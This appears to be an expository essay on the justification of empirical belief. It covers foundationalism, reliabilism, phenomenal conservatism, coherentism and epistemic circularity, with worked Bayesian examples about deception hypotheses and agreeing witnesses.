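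On this theory, how many basic beliefs people have depends on how the world happens to be. If evolution gave them good eyes and memories, they have a great many. The theory doesn't limit basic beliefs to familiar sources, and BonJour used this against it. He imagined Norman, who has reliable clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that such a power exists. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief is true and comes from a reliable process, yet Norman seems unjustified in holding it. Jack Lyons replies that the case changes if Norman belongs to an alien species whose sense organs evolved to detect such things. Norman's belief then looks much like an ordinary perceptual one, even if he knows nothing about the organs.

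The opposite problem arises if reliability is *necessary* for justification. Suppose a deceiving demon gives someone exactly the same experiences as the woman, and she reasons from them in exactly the same way. The victim's beliefs are mostly false, so on Goldman's account they are unjustified, although she has done everything the woman has done. Goldman later suggested that the victim is justified only in the weak sense of being blameless. But a person who reasons terribly and can't detect it may be blameless too, and the careful victim seems to be doing better than that person.

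### Sellars's dilemma

BonJour developed an objection, inspired by Wilfrid Sellars, to the idea that experience can end the regress. Suppose the woman is aware of a white patch in her visual field. Either this awareness includes taking something to be so, such as classifying the patch as white, or it doesn't. If it does, it can support her belief that something is white. But she could have classified the patch wrongly, so we can ask what justifies the classification, and the regress continues. If the awareness doesn't include taking anything to be so, there is nothing to justify, but then it is hard to see how it favors "this is white" over "this is green". A blow to the head has no content either, and it might cause a belief without being a reason for it.

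Fumerton accepts that awareness of the patch alone justifies nothing. He thinks that awareness of the patch, the thought and their correspondence together can justify a belief, because the thought supplies the content and being acquainted with the fit between thought and patch is not a further judgment that someone could get wrong. In *Internalist Foundationalism and the Sellarsian Dilemma*, Hasan (2013) prefers this reply to phenomenal conservatism and to the reply BonJour gave after becoming a foundationalist.

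Pryor and Huemer say that an experience can have content without needing justification. The Müller-Lyer lines support this view. Nobody criticizes a person for still seeing the lines as unequal after learning that they are equal, since she can't reason her way out of how they look. It is harder to explain why such an experience should support a belief. Fears also have content, but being afraid that there are ghosts is no reason to believe in them. According to Moretti's *In defence of dogmatism*, Pryor answers that perceptual experience comes with a feeling of ascertaining that something is true, which fears and hopes lack. This feeling identifies the states he has in mind, but it is less clear that it makes a belief any more likely to be true.

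Reliabilists claim only that the process leading from the woman's eyes to her belief usually produces true beliefs. They can ignore the dilemma because they never claimed that her experience gives her a reason.

### BonJour's argument against basic beliefs

In a book of 1985, BonJour argued that no belief about the world can be basic, whatever theory of basic beliefs one prefers. Howard-Snyder (1998), in *BonJour's 'Basic Antifoundationalist Argument' and the Doctrine of the Given*, sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

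1. Suppose that someone has a basic belief about the world.
2. For any belief to be justified, there must be some reason that makes it probable.
3. It is justified for a particular person only if she possesses that reason herself.
4. To possess it, she must justifiably believe the premises of an argument that the belief is likely to be true.
5. At least one of those premises must be about the world of experience.
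6. So her supposedly basic belief depends on another justified belief about the world, and is not basic after all.

The argument in step 4 always has the same form: this belief has a certain feature, and beliefs with that feature are very likely to be true. Suppose the feature is that the belief came from looking at something in good light. Then the woman must justifiably believe that she was looking in good light and that beliefs formed this way are usually true. Klein asked foundationalists a similar question.

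Many foundationalists reply that BonJour has confused being justified with knowing, or being able to show, that one is justified. The woman needs to know something about good light to establish that her belief is justified, but looking at the wall may be enough for her to know what is on it. Pryor makes this distinction central to his account and borrows a comparison from Robert Audi, who notes that a small child can have a good character without being able to defend it against criticism.

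Howard-Snyder adds that step 3, as BonJour explains it, simply denies what foundationalists believe. Together with step 4, it would also mean that nobody is justified in believing anything, including BonJour's premises. If a belief is justified only when the person justifiably believes that it has the right feature, then that second belief must meet the same condition, and so must a third. By the fourth, she has to believe something about her belief about her belief about her belief, which hardly anyone can keep in mind. Coherentism, which BonJour was defending at the time, has the same problem, because a person would have to be justified in believing that her beliefs cohere and that coherent beliefs are likely to be true.

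BonJour defended step 3 by arguing that believing something without access to a reason is irresponsible. Howard-Snyder answers with a man who investigates as carefully as he can and finds an argument that looks conclusive but contains a subtle mistake. The man believes its conclusion responsibly, which shows that a responsible believer may lack a reason that really makes his belief likely to be true. But he at least *thought* he had such a reason, while Norman doesn't think he has one, so those who find Norman unjustified still find step 3 somewhat plausible. The distinction between being justified and knowing that one is justified does defeat the claim that basic beliefs are impossible. It also means that the woman could be justified in trusting her eyes without being able to tell that she is.

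### White's Bayesian objection

Roger White's objection to dogmatism relies on the rules of probability rather than on what a person can say in her own defense. Bayesians hold that rational degrees of confidence obey those rules. They also hold that when a person learns something new, her confidence in any other claim should equal her earlier confidence in it on the supposition that the new information was true.

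White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, considers a man who looks at the end of his arm and seems to see a hand. He might have the same experience if surgeons had replaced his hand with a perfect plastic copy, or if he were a brain in a vat. Pryor thinks the man can be justified in believing that he sees a hand without independent justification for rejecting such possibilities. To see why White disagrees, suppose that the man's degrees of confidence are as follows:

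| Possibility | Before looking | After seeming to see a hand |
|---|---|---|
| There is a hand, and he has a hand-like experience | 0.90 | 0.989 |
| He is deceived, and he has a hand-like experience | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| He has no hand-like experience | 0.09 | 0 |

The experience rules out the last row. The other two add up to 0.91, so he divides each of them by 0.91 to make the total 1 again. He is now more confident that there is a hand, as he should be. But his confidence that he is being deceived has also risen, from 0.010 to about 0.011. Bayes's theorem shows why. If D is the deception hypothesis and E is the fact that he has the experience, then:

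P(D given E) = P(E given D) × P(D) / P(E)

An experience can't be evidence against a hypothesis that guarantees it. D includes his having the experience, so P(E given D) is 1, and P(D given E) equals P(D) divided by P(E). Since P(E) is less than 1, the result is larger than P(D).

White also concludes that the man's confidence in the hand, even after looking, is below the confidence he *already had* that he wasn't being deceived. If there is a hand, he is not being deceived in this way, so he can't be more confident of the hand than he is that there is no deception, and his confidence that there is no deception has just dropped from 0.990 to 0.989. White gives another case with a much larger drop. While a man sleeps, someone draws one of three cards at random and follows its instruction: replace the man's hands with fakes, leave them alone, or remove them and leave stumps. The man knows all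 this. When he wakes and seems to see a hand, his confidence that his hands haven't been replaced with fakes falls from 2/3 to 1/2, because he can rule out the stumps but not the fakes.

These results suggest that trust must come before the evidence. In the table, the man thinks a hand is ninety times as likely as deception both before and after he looks. If he had started out thinking them equally likely, he would still think so after looking, even repeatedly. He may have learned from past experience that plastic hands are rare, but he can't have learned from it that he isn't the victim of a lifelong deception, since that hypothesis predicts the same experience. His ninety-to-one confidence then amounts to default trust in his senses. White thinks the man needs independent justification for this trust. Wright (2007), in *The Perils of Dogmatism*, also rejects dogmatism, but prefers to treat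 such trust as an entitlement, a right to accept something without evidence for it.

Nicholas Silins replies that the man may need justification for ruling out deception without basing his belief about the hand on that justification. Anyone who is justified in believing that he sees a hand is also justified in believing that he exists, but nobody infers that he sees a hand from the fact that he exists. Moretti is not convinced, because White's result limits how confident the man can be of the hand by how confident he already was that he wasn't deceived, and the natural explanation is that the first depends on the second.

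Moretti himself replies that White has chosen the wrong evidence. White's calculation starts from the man's belief that *it appears to him* that there is a hand, which is compatible with deception. A dogmatist thinks the evidence is the experience itself, whose content is that *there is a hand*, and that content excludes deception. Moretti therefore thinks the calculation doesn't apply to the experience. He also works out the result if the experience directly raises confidence that there is a hand. If looking raises that confidence from 0.90 to 0.989, 0.011 is left for the other two rows. Dividing this between them in the old ratio of one to nine lowers the probability of deception to about 0.001, a tenth of what it was.

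The weakness of this alternative calculation is that it takes the figure of 0.989 as given. It shows how the man should adjust his other beliefs once the experience has raised his confidence in the hand, but not why an experience should raise it that much, or at all. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Not So Phenomenal!*, find problems for phenomenal conservatism under both methods of updating. Other dogmatists would change the theory of probability itself. Smith (2017), in *Intuitionistic probability and the bayesian objection to dogmatism*, discusses a proposal by David Jehle and Brian Weatherson, who observe that White's result fails in probability theory based on intuitionistic logic. That logic does not assume that every statement is either true or false, and giving up this assumption is a large change to make for the sake of a theory of perception.

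Moretti also agrees with White that the man has less justification for ruling out deception once he notices how things appear to him. In *Phenomenal conservatism and the problem of reflective awareness*, he argues that people can easily lose the justification they get from seemings by thinking about them and their possible causes. McAllister (2024), in *Seeming and reflective awareness*, argues that phenomenal conservatism still offers a better response to skepticism than the rival view that Moretti and Kevin McCain prefer. If Moretti is right, dogmatism works best for people who never ask about their experiences, so it works less well for the woman at the station, who has been answering questions about hers for some time.

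### Seemings with a bad cause

Experiences can also come from fears, wishes and prejudices. Suppose Jill is afraid that Jack is angry with her, and her fear makes his neutral face look angry. If she doesn't know that her fear is having this effect, she has no defeater, so on Huemer's principle she has some justification for believing that he is angry. Many philosophers find this hard to accept.

Pryor replies to a related worry, that what people believe affects what they see. Someone who thinks she is looking at a carrot is likely to see it as more orange than she otherwise would. Pryor points out that sunglasses also change how things look, and no one thinks they are among the wearer's reasons for what she believes. So the carrot viewer's beliefs about carrots may affect her experience without being part of her justification. This is a good answer to the claim that perceptual justification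 always rests on background beliefs, but it doesn't show that an experience justifies a belief no matter what produced the experience.

Huemer accepts that Jill is justified. He compares people like her to someone who wrote a false diary entry about petting a black cat and reads it ten years later, having forgotten that it was false. It is reasonable for him to believe the entry, even if an irrational belief led him to write it. The comparison works if justification depends only on how things seem to the person now. But diaries are good evidence because people mostly write down what happened, while Jill's fear would make Jack look angry whatever mood he was in. If her fear also affects how she sees him tomorrow, experiences that could correct her belief will seem to confirm it, and her trust in her eyes will blind her even though she never decides to ignore anything.

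Recent work further challenges the claim that seemings are enough to justify beliefs. *The problem of mutual defeat in Strong Phenomenal Conservatism* (2026) examines the version on which a justified belief *always* requires a seeming. A stick half under water looks bent but feels straight. Each appearance counts against the other, so it is unclear why we should trust either one. The paper argues that neither the strength nor the number of appearances solves the problem. If so, such cases would not be settled by a principle considered in *On the Global Ambitions of Phenomenal Conservatism*, that people may believe whatever seems true strongly enough on balance. The 2026 paper concludes that a person needs some justified beliefs that don't ultimately come from appearances, and recommends a weaker version of the view.

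McCain argues instead that appearances justify a belief because the belief's truth best explains them. This gives the woman a reason to trust her eyes, where Huemer gives her only a presumption in their favor, but it is also a harder condition to meet. McAllister (2026), in *Phenomenal Explanationism and Doxastic Justification*, stresses that a belief is justified only if the person bases it on her justification in the right way, and few people believe the timetable because they have a view about what best explains its appearance. Hasan (2026), in *A Critique of Phenomenal Explanationism*, argues that McCain's answer to skepticism about memory has a gap, and questions whether skeptical explanations have the extra theoretical commitments that are supposed to make them worse.

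Jill's case also bears on whether a basic belief is justified or merely trusted. If she is justified, then justification may be little more than trusting how things look when one has no reason for doubt. Such trust is reasonable, but it is hard to see what it has to do with whether Jack is angry. If she is not justified, then a justified basic belief needs something more than a seeming, such as a reliable process or a cause other than fear. The woman's beliefs about the timetable probably meet this requirement, but neither she nor Jill can tell whether her own beliefs do just by looking harder. Jill would do better to ask Jack, or to remember that he was cheerful an hour ago and that she has been wrong about his moods before.

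## Coherentism: beliefs that support one another

Coherentists hold that all justification of beliefs about the world comes from fitting into a system of beliefs that support one another, and that the system needs no basic beliefs underneath it. For example, when Jill asks Jack whether he is angry, she compares his answer with how his face looks and what she remembers of him. She could be wrong about any of these, but comparing them still helps her judge whether he is angry.

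Otto Neurath compared people revising their beliefs to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea. They can replace any plank, but they have to stand on the others while they do it, and they never reach a dry dock. W. V. Quine wrote of a web of belief that meets experience only at its edges. If no train comes at 9:10, the woman at the station can give up her belief about the timetable, her watch or the platform, but she can't determine which from the observation alone. Both images describe well how people change their minds, but they don't explain why a coherent set of beliefs should match anything outside it.

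### Why a system is not a circle

The regress argument assumes that a line of support cannot justify a belief by leading back to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains that a coherentist can agree that it is useless to defend C with B, B with A, and A with C. She rejects the assumption that justification passes from one belief to the next in a line. In the theory BonJour published in 1985, justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, which is justified because it is coherent. A particular belief is justified because it belongs to that system. Everyday arguments look linear only because people stop when they reach something that nobody present doubts.

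Critics reply that the reasoning is still circular, because the system's coherence depends on beliefs that support one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* answers that mutual support is not obviously a fault. Suppose someone believes that Moe is wincing, squealing and yelling "that hurts", and that he is in pain. The pain explains the behavior, and the behavior is evidence of the pain. Support also runs both ways in probability theory, because if A makes B more probable, B makes A more probable. But two beliefs can raise each other's probability even if neither is justified to begin with, so coherentists still have to show that mutual support can produce justification.

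Coherence also requires more than consistency. The beliefs that Joan is sitting, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that tomorrow is Wednesday are consistent but unrelated. BonJour held that a system becomes more coherent as its beliefs become more closely connected by inference, and less coherent if it splits into unrelated parts or contains anomalies it cannot explain. He did not say how to weigh these factors against each other. At first he also required logical consistency. But a careful historian can be justified in believing every claim in her book while believing, from experience, that the book contains a mistake somewhere. BonJour later agreed that her beliefs are justified although they cannot all be true, and he gave up the requirement.

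### Contact with the world

The isolation objection is that if coherence is only a relation among beliefs, a justified system of beliefs might have no connection with the world. Olsson (2002) remarks in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that a well-composed novel may be more coherent than reality. Suppose the woman's beliefs stopped changing at breakfast. She is now on the platform with a train in front of her, but she still believes that she is buttering toast, and this belief agrees perfectly with everything else she believes. Her beliefs are as coherent as they were at breakfast, but it is hard to accept that they are equally justified.

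BonJour's answer relied on what he called cognitively spontaneous beliefs, which simply occur to a person without inference or choice. When he looks at his desk, he finds himself believing that there is a red book on it. He can then argue as follows:

1. I have a spontaneous visual belief, of a certain kind, that there is a red book on the desk.
2. Conditions are good for forming beliefs of that kind.
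3. Spontaneous beliefs of that kind, formed in such conditions, are very likely to be true.
4. So there is probably a red book on the desk.

Other beliefs in a system can justify a spontaneous belief even though its cause lies outside the system. But not every spontaneous belief can be justified this way. A person who knows little about cars may find himself believing that a Lotus has just gone by, but he has no reason to think he is good at recognizing them. BonJour also required any system that contains justified beliefs about the world to include the belief that a reasonable variety of its spontaneous beliefs are likely to be true. This Observation Requirement keeps a believer from protecting a system by dismissing every observation that conflicts with it.

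Hauptli (2013), in a *Supplement* to his lectures on BonJour's book, points out that the believer has to judge from within her own system whether her spontaneous beliefs are reliable, so the promised connection with the world is again a relation among beliefs. The same difficulty arises with the rival-systems objection that many incompatible systems may be equally coherent. A novelist could invent a system that contains "my spontaneous beliefs are usually true" and "I spontaneously believe that there is a dragon on the desk". On paper, this system meets the Observation Requirement as well as anyone's real beliefs do.

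BonJour first replied that somebody must hold the system and apply it. A person who tried to live by the dragon system would soon find that the dragon beliefs did not occur to him. BonJour withdrew this reply in *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997). To find out which beliefs really occur to him, the person needs direct awareness of his own mind, but a coherentist may count only the coherence of his *belief* that they occur. In *Reply to BonJour* (1997), Haack traces the problem to an ambiguity in the requirement. Requiring only that people believe some of their beliefs come from experience doesn't guarantee any contact with the world. Contact is guaranteed if some of their beliefs must really come from experience, but then justification no longer depends only on relations among beliefs.

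BonJour concluded that no thoroughgoing coherentism could work, although he still expected the correct theory to have a large coherentist component. By 1999 he was calling coherentism "pretty obviously untenable, indeed hopeless" (quoted in *Coherentism*).

A coherentist could also reply that perceiving is a kind of believing, so whatever a person sees automatically enters her system of beliefs. But the Müller-Lyer lines look unequal even to people who know they are equal, so at least some perceptual experience is not belief.

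### Knowing what one believes

BonJour was an internalist, so he thought a believer must be able to tell that her beliefs cohere. To do that, she needs roughly correct beliefs about what she believes, and these seem to need justification too. Their coherence with her other beliefs cannot justify them, because she has to rely on them to judge what coheres.

Hauptli (2013), in *Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, describes BonJour's solution, the Doxastic Presumption. Anyone who asks whether her beliefs are justified already takes it that she has approximately the beliefs she thinks she has. BonJour said the presumption describes something she unavoidably does when she raises the question, and is not a premise in her reasoning. He admitted that it does not answer a skeptic who doubts that her picture of her own beliefs is accurate. Robert Fogelin objected that BonJour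 was left with a bare assumption, Agrippa's mode of hypothesis. Michael Williams argued that if nothing justifies her beliefs about her beliefs, then by BonJour's own internalist standards they are unjustified. Both objections seem right as criticisms of a theory that was supposed to leave nothing unsupported. But the presumption may still be reasonable, and BonJour's remark that nobody can reflect without it at least begins to explain why.

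Even with a perfect list of her beliefs, she might be unable to tell whether they are consistent. Christopher Cherniak considered someone who tests 138 independent beliefs for consistency by checking every combination of true and false. If each combination took as long as light needs to cross a proton, the test would take more than twenty billion years. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that coherentists need not require anyone to check, because it may be enough that her beliefs *are* consistent. But then she is justified by a fact she can't establish. BonJour saw that if facts like that can justify beliefs, it would be simpler to appeal to the reliability of her eyes.

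Keith Lehrer's coherentism is less demanding, because nobody has to survey a whole system. He starts from acceptance, a considered attitude toward a claim, taken with the aim of getting at the truth. A person can accept a claim without believing it. A racist juror, for example, may accept on the evidence that a black defendant is innocent while still believing him guilty. A person is justified in accepting something if what she accepts allows her to meet the objections to it. If a critic suggests that she is hallucinating the tree in front of her, she may answer that she is awake and sober. The critic can also object that she can't judge whether she is hallucinating. To meet objections of this sort, Lehrer relies on the general principle "I am trustworthy in what I accept", given that she aims to accept only what is true.

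Lehrer calls this principle a keystone, the stone in an arch that holds the others in place and is held by them. The principle supports the other things she accepts, and it applies to itself because she accepts it too. Engel (2012), in *Trust and the doxastic family*, argues that it cannot support itself. If her self-trust is a practical choice, it doesn't show that what she accepts is true. If it is a judgment about truth, it must rest on a belief that she is reliable, for which she needs evidence.

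Engel's objection is stronger because a fortune-teller can accept the same principle about herself, and her beliefs will then support one another in the same way. Lehrer can reasonably reply that she is wrong about her trustworthiness, so she has at most a personal justification that falls short of knowledge. But then the difference between her and the woman at the station is how trustworthy they are, since their justifications have the same circular structure.

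### Ten suspects and several poor witnesses

C. I. Lewis's argument about chains of probabilities failed, but he had a better one about coherence. He imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone is weak evidence, but if the story were false, their agreement would be a remarkable coincidence. Lewis thought memories could support one another in the same way. *Can we trust our memories?* (Olsson and Shogenji, 2004) also attributes to him the claim that agreement has no effect unless each item has some credibility of its own. BonJour accepted that agreeing items can support one another but rejected this condition. He thought the witness example showed that coherence could create justification from nothing.

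A simple case helps to decide between them. One of ten suspects committed a burglary, and each is equally likely to have done it. Every witness names the culprit with probability r and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. The witnesses have no contact with one another, and n of them all name Smith. If Smith is guilty, the chance of this is r^n. If he is innocent, each witness had a (1 − r)/9 chance of naming him. Bayes's theorem then gives:

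P(Smith is guilty) = r^n / [r^n + 9((1 − r)/9)^n]

| r | One report | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

At r = 0.1 the witnesses do no better than people picking names at random. Three of them will agree on a name only once in a hundred times, but they are as likely to agree on Smith if he is innocent as if he is guilty. At r = 0.2 each witness is still wrong four times out of five, but if five of them name Smith, the probability that he is guilty is 87 percent, because each report multiplies the odds of his guilt by 2.25. At r = 0.1 the factor is 1, so no number of reports changes the odds. If the witnesses do worse than chance, their agreement on Smith is evidence that he is innocent.

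Huemer in 1997 and Olsson in 2002 gave general proofs of this point. They assume that each report alone leaves the probability of the claim unchanged, so it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. They also assume that the reports are independent, meaning that once we fix whether the claim is true, getting one report doesn't change the chance of getting the other. The chance of getting both reports is then the product of their separate chances, so it is also the same whether the claim is true or false. The two reports together therefore leave the probability of the claim unchanged.

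The assumption of independence is stronger than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis used a weaker one, which allows reports that are useless individually to provide evidence together. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all the witnesses always name the culprit, and a 90 percent chance that they all always name an innocent suspect at random. One report naming Smith leaves the probability of his guilt at 0.10. A second raises it to 0.50, and a third to 0.90. Two honest witnesses always agree, whereas two dishonest ones would agree only one time in nine, so agreement is evidence that the witnesses are honest.

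BonJour was right that reports with no individual weight can sometimes jointly justify a belief. But they do so here only because we gave the witnesses a 10 percent chance of being honest before hearing them. If that chance had been zero, no amount of agreement would have justified the belief. Some initial credibility is therefore necessary, but it can belong to the witnesses as a group rather than to any single report.

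The calculations also assume that the witnesses did not copy one another. If four of the five repeated what the first said, the five reports provide only as much evidence as one, and at r = 0.2 the probability is 0.20. The same problem affects the agreement of sight, touch and memory if they might share a cause of error. A lifelong deception of the kind White discusses would make them agree perfectly, so their agreement can't count against it.

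### More coherent but less probable

Agreement among witnesses who are more reliable than chance is good evidence. Coherentists need a more general claim, because they say that beliefs are justified when they are coherent *enough*. If coherence comes in degrees, a more coherent system should be more likely to be true, at least when other things are equal. Olsson proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee this, as did Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann.

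Olsson (2002) discusses two ways to measure how coherent two claims A and B are. One divides the probability that both are true by the probability that at least one is. The other, proposed by Tomoji Shogenji, is P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)]. The first measure gives its maximum score, 1, whether two witnesses both name Smith or both say only "Smith, Jones or Brown". With ten equally likely suspects, Shogenji's measure gives 10 for the first pair of reports and about 3.3 for the vaguer pair, because agreement on something specific is more striking.

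Olsson's theorem concerns two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose each witness has a fixed chance of knowing who the culprit is and names him if she knows. Otherwise she picks any suspect at random. Two witnesses name Smith, and these are the probabilities that he is guilty:

| Chance that each witness knows | Two suspects | Ten suspects |
|---|---|---|
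| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

With ten suspects the agreement is more striking, but Smith was less likely to be guilty in the first place. His low starting probability matters more if the witnesses seldom know the answer, and the agreement matters more if they often do. Shogenji's measure rates the reports as more coherent when there are ten suspects, yet in the top row they are less likely to be true. A measure that ranked the cases the other way would fail in the bottom row, where the reports are more likely to be true with ten suspects. Only a measure that gives both cases the same score avoids these failures, but it doesn't distinguish between the cases at all.

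One might object that other things are not equal in this example, because the number of suspects changes the initial probability of Smith's guilt. Bovens and Hartmann had already addressed this objection by comparing three-claim stories that had the same initial probability and equally reliable witnesses. They still found pairs in which one story ends up more probable if the witnesses are poor, and the other if they are good.

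Both theorems assume that the witnesses are independent and individually credible, and that coherence depends only on the probabilities of what the reports say. Huemer questions this last assumption in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*. He also came to regard his 1997 proof against BonJour as mistaken because he no longer accepted its account of independence. Other defenders want to hold more things fixed when comparing two systems. That may be reasonable, but holding enough fixed would tie coherence to truth by definition. Ted Poston argues that the difficulty comes from using probability theory at all, and that it doesn't arise on Paul Thagard's theory, which measures coherence by how well claims explain one another. However, Thagard's theory gives observation reports some acceptability of their own.

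A more modest defense is that coherence is a good guide most of the time. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, higher coherence usually went with higher probability on almost all the established measures of coherence. This fits ordinary experience. When the woman's watch and the station clock disagree, she has good reason to think something is wrong. But the disagreement doesn't give her a reason to believe whichever system is most coherent, and pure coherentism needs such a reason.

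### Crosswords and a little initial credibility

Lewis therefore adopted weak foundationalism, the view that memories and observations have a little credibility of their own, which agreement among them can raise. Susan Haack thinks this is an unstable compromise. If experience gives a basic belief only part of its justification, other beliefs should be able to supply some of the rest, but then it is unclear why the belief counts as basic. A person who sees a dog in the room also relies on what she knows about dogs and about where she is. Haack objects to excluding these beliefs from the initial justification and then counting them as additional support.

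Susan Haack's theory, foundherentism, compares a justified belief to an entry in a crossword. The clue corresponds to experience and the crossing entries to other beliefs. How confident a solver should be of an entry depends on how well it fits the clue and the crossing entries, how secure the crossing entries are independently of it, and how much of the puzzle is complete. The second condition prevents a vicious circle. If the only reason to write TRAIN across is the T of TIMETABLE down, the solver can't count TRAIN as a reason for TIMETABLE, but she can check TIMETABLE against its own clue.

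BonJour thinks a theory of this general kind is promising, but he doubts that Haack has explained how experience can be evidence. On her account an experience can only cause a belief, because it has no content that could support one logically. She represents its contribution by a statement about the person, for example that things look to him as they normally look to someone with a well-lit rabbit a yard away. BonJour asks how this statement becomes available to the person as evidence. Haack replies that the person need not believe the statement, which only has to be true of him. She adds that our ordinary idea of the evidence of the senses already includes the assumption that we normally perceive the things around us. If an evil demon were deceiving us, our standards of justification would not lead us to the truth, and she thinks no other standards would either.

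A crossword solver can also assume that somebody wrote the clues to fit the answers. Haack's theory relies on the corresponding assumption about experience, without an argument for it. Setting r at 0.2 rather than 0.1 in the witness calculation is also an assumption made without argument. We could justify the figure for one witness by looking up how often she has been right. Nobody can do this for sight, memory and the other sources all at once, because looking up a record requires some of them. The initial credibility that weak foundationalism gives these sources is therefore default trust, or at least the beginning of it.

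It is much less trust than people place in their eyes, and even a little may be enough. Someone who gives her witnesses a one-in-ten chance of being honest doesn't yet rely on what they say, but after three matching reports she can. Trusting them this much also doesn't stop her from noticing dishonesty. If the second witness had named Jones, she would have known at once that these witnesses were not honest.

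Besides this small initial credibility, she depends on her own memory and hearing. When the third witness speaks, she has to remember what the other two said and assume that she heard all three correctly. While she works out how much their agreement is worth, she gives her memory and hearing far more than a one-in-ten chance of being right. She can treat any one of these in turn as a doubtful witness, as Neurath's sailors can replace any plank, but she must trust the others while she does so.

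## Circularity: testing a source by its own output

A person who doubts her watch can check it against the station clock. But when she wants to know whether sight, memory or induction is reliable at all, she seems to need that same source to gather the evidence.

### The search for independent evidence

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, considers how someone might avoid this circularity when testing the senses. Suppose a man glances out of his kitchen window and believes that there is a goldfinch outside. His wife can check by looking, but then she relies on her own eyes. She could set up a camera, but someone has to look at the photographs or read the output of a machine that analyzes them. Alston also imagines a science of ecology so advanced that ecologists could infer that a goldfinch must be at the window, much as astronomers inferred Neptune's position before anyone had seen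 it. But the ecologists would have built their science on observations, and they would need more observations of the neighborhood to apply it to this window.

Indirect arguments run into the same problem. People who trust their senses make successful predictions, and independent observers mostly agree about what is in front of them. Both facts would be surprising if the senses were unreliable. But we have to look to find out whether a prediction succeeded, and we have to listen to other observers to find out whether they agree. One might also argue that evolution would have eliminated animals with badly misleading senses, but biologists learned about evolution by using their own senses to examine fossils and living things.

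Alston finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all "basic" sources, meaning that any otherwise good argument for the reliability of one of them will use premises drawn from it. Memory is a clear case, since the woman at the station had to rely on her memory to know that it had a good record. But Alston does not claim to have ruled out every independent argument. Someone might still prove by pure reasoning that the senses are reliable, as Descartes tried to do.

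David Hume gave the classic argument about induction in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). People expect bread to nourish them tomorrow because it has nourished them in the past. Hume asked what justifies this inference, which assumes that the future will resemble the past. Logic alone can't establish that assumption, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Past experience can't establish it either, because concluding that nature will stay regular from the fact that it has been regular so far already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Anyone who tries to prove the assumption this way, Hume wrote, "must be evidently going in a circle". The weaker claim that bread will *probably* nourish us has the same problem, because past frequencies are a guide to future probabilities only if the future resembles the past.

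Hume thought that people expect bread to nourish them out of habit, and that no argument could have produced this expectation. He did not conclude that they should give it up. His reasoning shows that experience can't support induction for someone who doesn't already rely on induction. It doesn't settle whether induction needs such support, and it doesn't count against a purely practical defense. Hans Reichenbach, for example, recommended induction as a good bet without showing that it will succeed.

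The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky begins his post *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008) with the same difficulty. He believes that the sun will rise tomorrow because it has risen on thousands of other days. He could appeal instead to the laws of gravitation and nuclear physics, but then he would have to explain why those laws will hold tomorrow. He could appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts, but if he trusts it because it has worked in the past, he faces the same question again.

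### Reid on trusting one faculty and not another

Some philosophers have tried to use a source they trust to justify trusting one they doubt. Descartes, for example, trusted reason and used it to argue that the senses are reliable. Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume, thought this preference for reason arbitrary. Reason and perception, he wrote, "came both out of the same shop", and a maker who had supplied one faulty faculty might well have supplied another.

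Reid did not think that any faculty could prove its own reliability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* reports his comparison with a man whose honesty is in question. It would be ridiculous to ask the man himself, since he will say he is honest either way. Reid's "same shop" argument therefore supports only treating the faculties alike. It works against someone who trusts reason completely and perception not at all, but a skeptic can treat them alike by trusting neither.

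Reid's own answer was that the reliability of our faculties is a first principle, which people know directly through common sense. The Encyclopedia raises two problems for this answer. First, the claim that our faculties are reliable is general and could have been false, so we can't simply see that it is true, as we can see that all triangles have three angles. Second, if common sense is a further faculty, we can ask how we know that it is reliable. If the answer is common sense again, Reid seems to be relying on common sense to establish its own reliability.

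### Alston's track-record argument

The simplest way to defend the senses is to point to their record:

1. On one occasion, Ann formed the perceptual belief that there was a tree in front of her, and there was a tree in front of her.
2. On another, Ben formed the perceptual belief that it was raining, and it was raining.
3. The list continues through a large and varied sample, in which, say, 97 percent of the beliefs are true.
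4. So sense experience is a reliable source of belief.

The most familiar kind of circularity is logical, where an argument's conclusion is also one of its premises, as in "the senses are reliable, so the senses are reliable". The track-record argument isn't circular in this way, because none of its premises is about reliability. But the person who offers it used her senses to find out that there was a tree and that it was raining. Alston calls an argument epistemically circular when someone relies on a source in arguing that the same source is reliable.

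Alston thinks that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. An argument can do this only if the person is justified in believing the premises and doesn't *first* need to be justified in believing the conclusion. The track-record argument seems to fail the second condition. If Ann has to be justified in trusting her senses before she can be justified in believing that there is a tree, the argument can't give her that prior justification. Alston replies that she doesn't need it. Suppose, as dogmatists say, that she is justified in believing that there is a tree if there looks to be one and she has no reason to think otherwise. Then she acts as if her senses were reliable when she accepts the premises, but she needs no justification for thinking that they are. On this view, and also on reliabilism, the premises can be justified first and can then support the conclusion.

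Alston admits that the argument can't persuade anyone who truly doubts the senses, because that person will doubt the premises too. It can only help someone who has always relied on her senses without thinking about it, by giving her a reason to believe explicitly that they are reliable.

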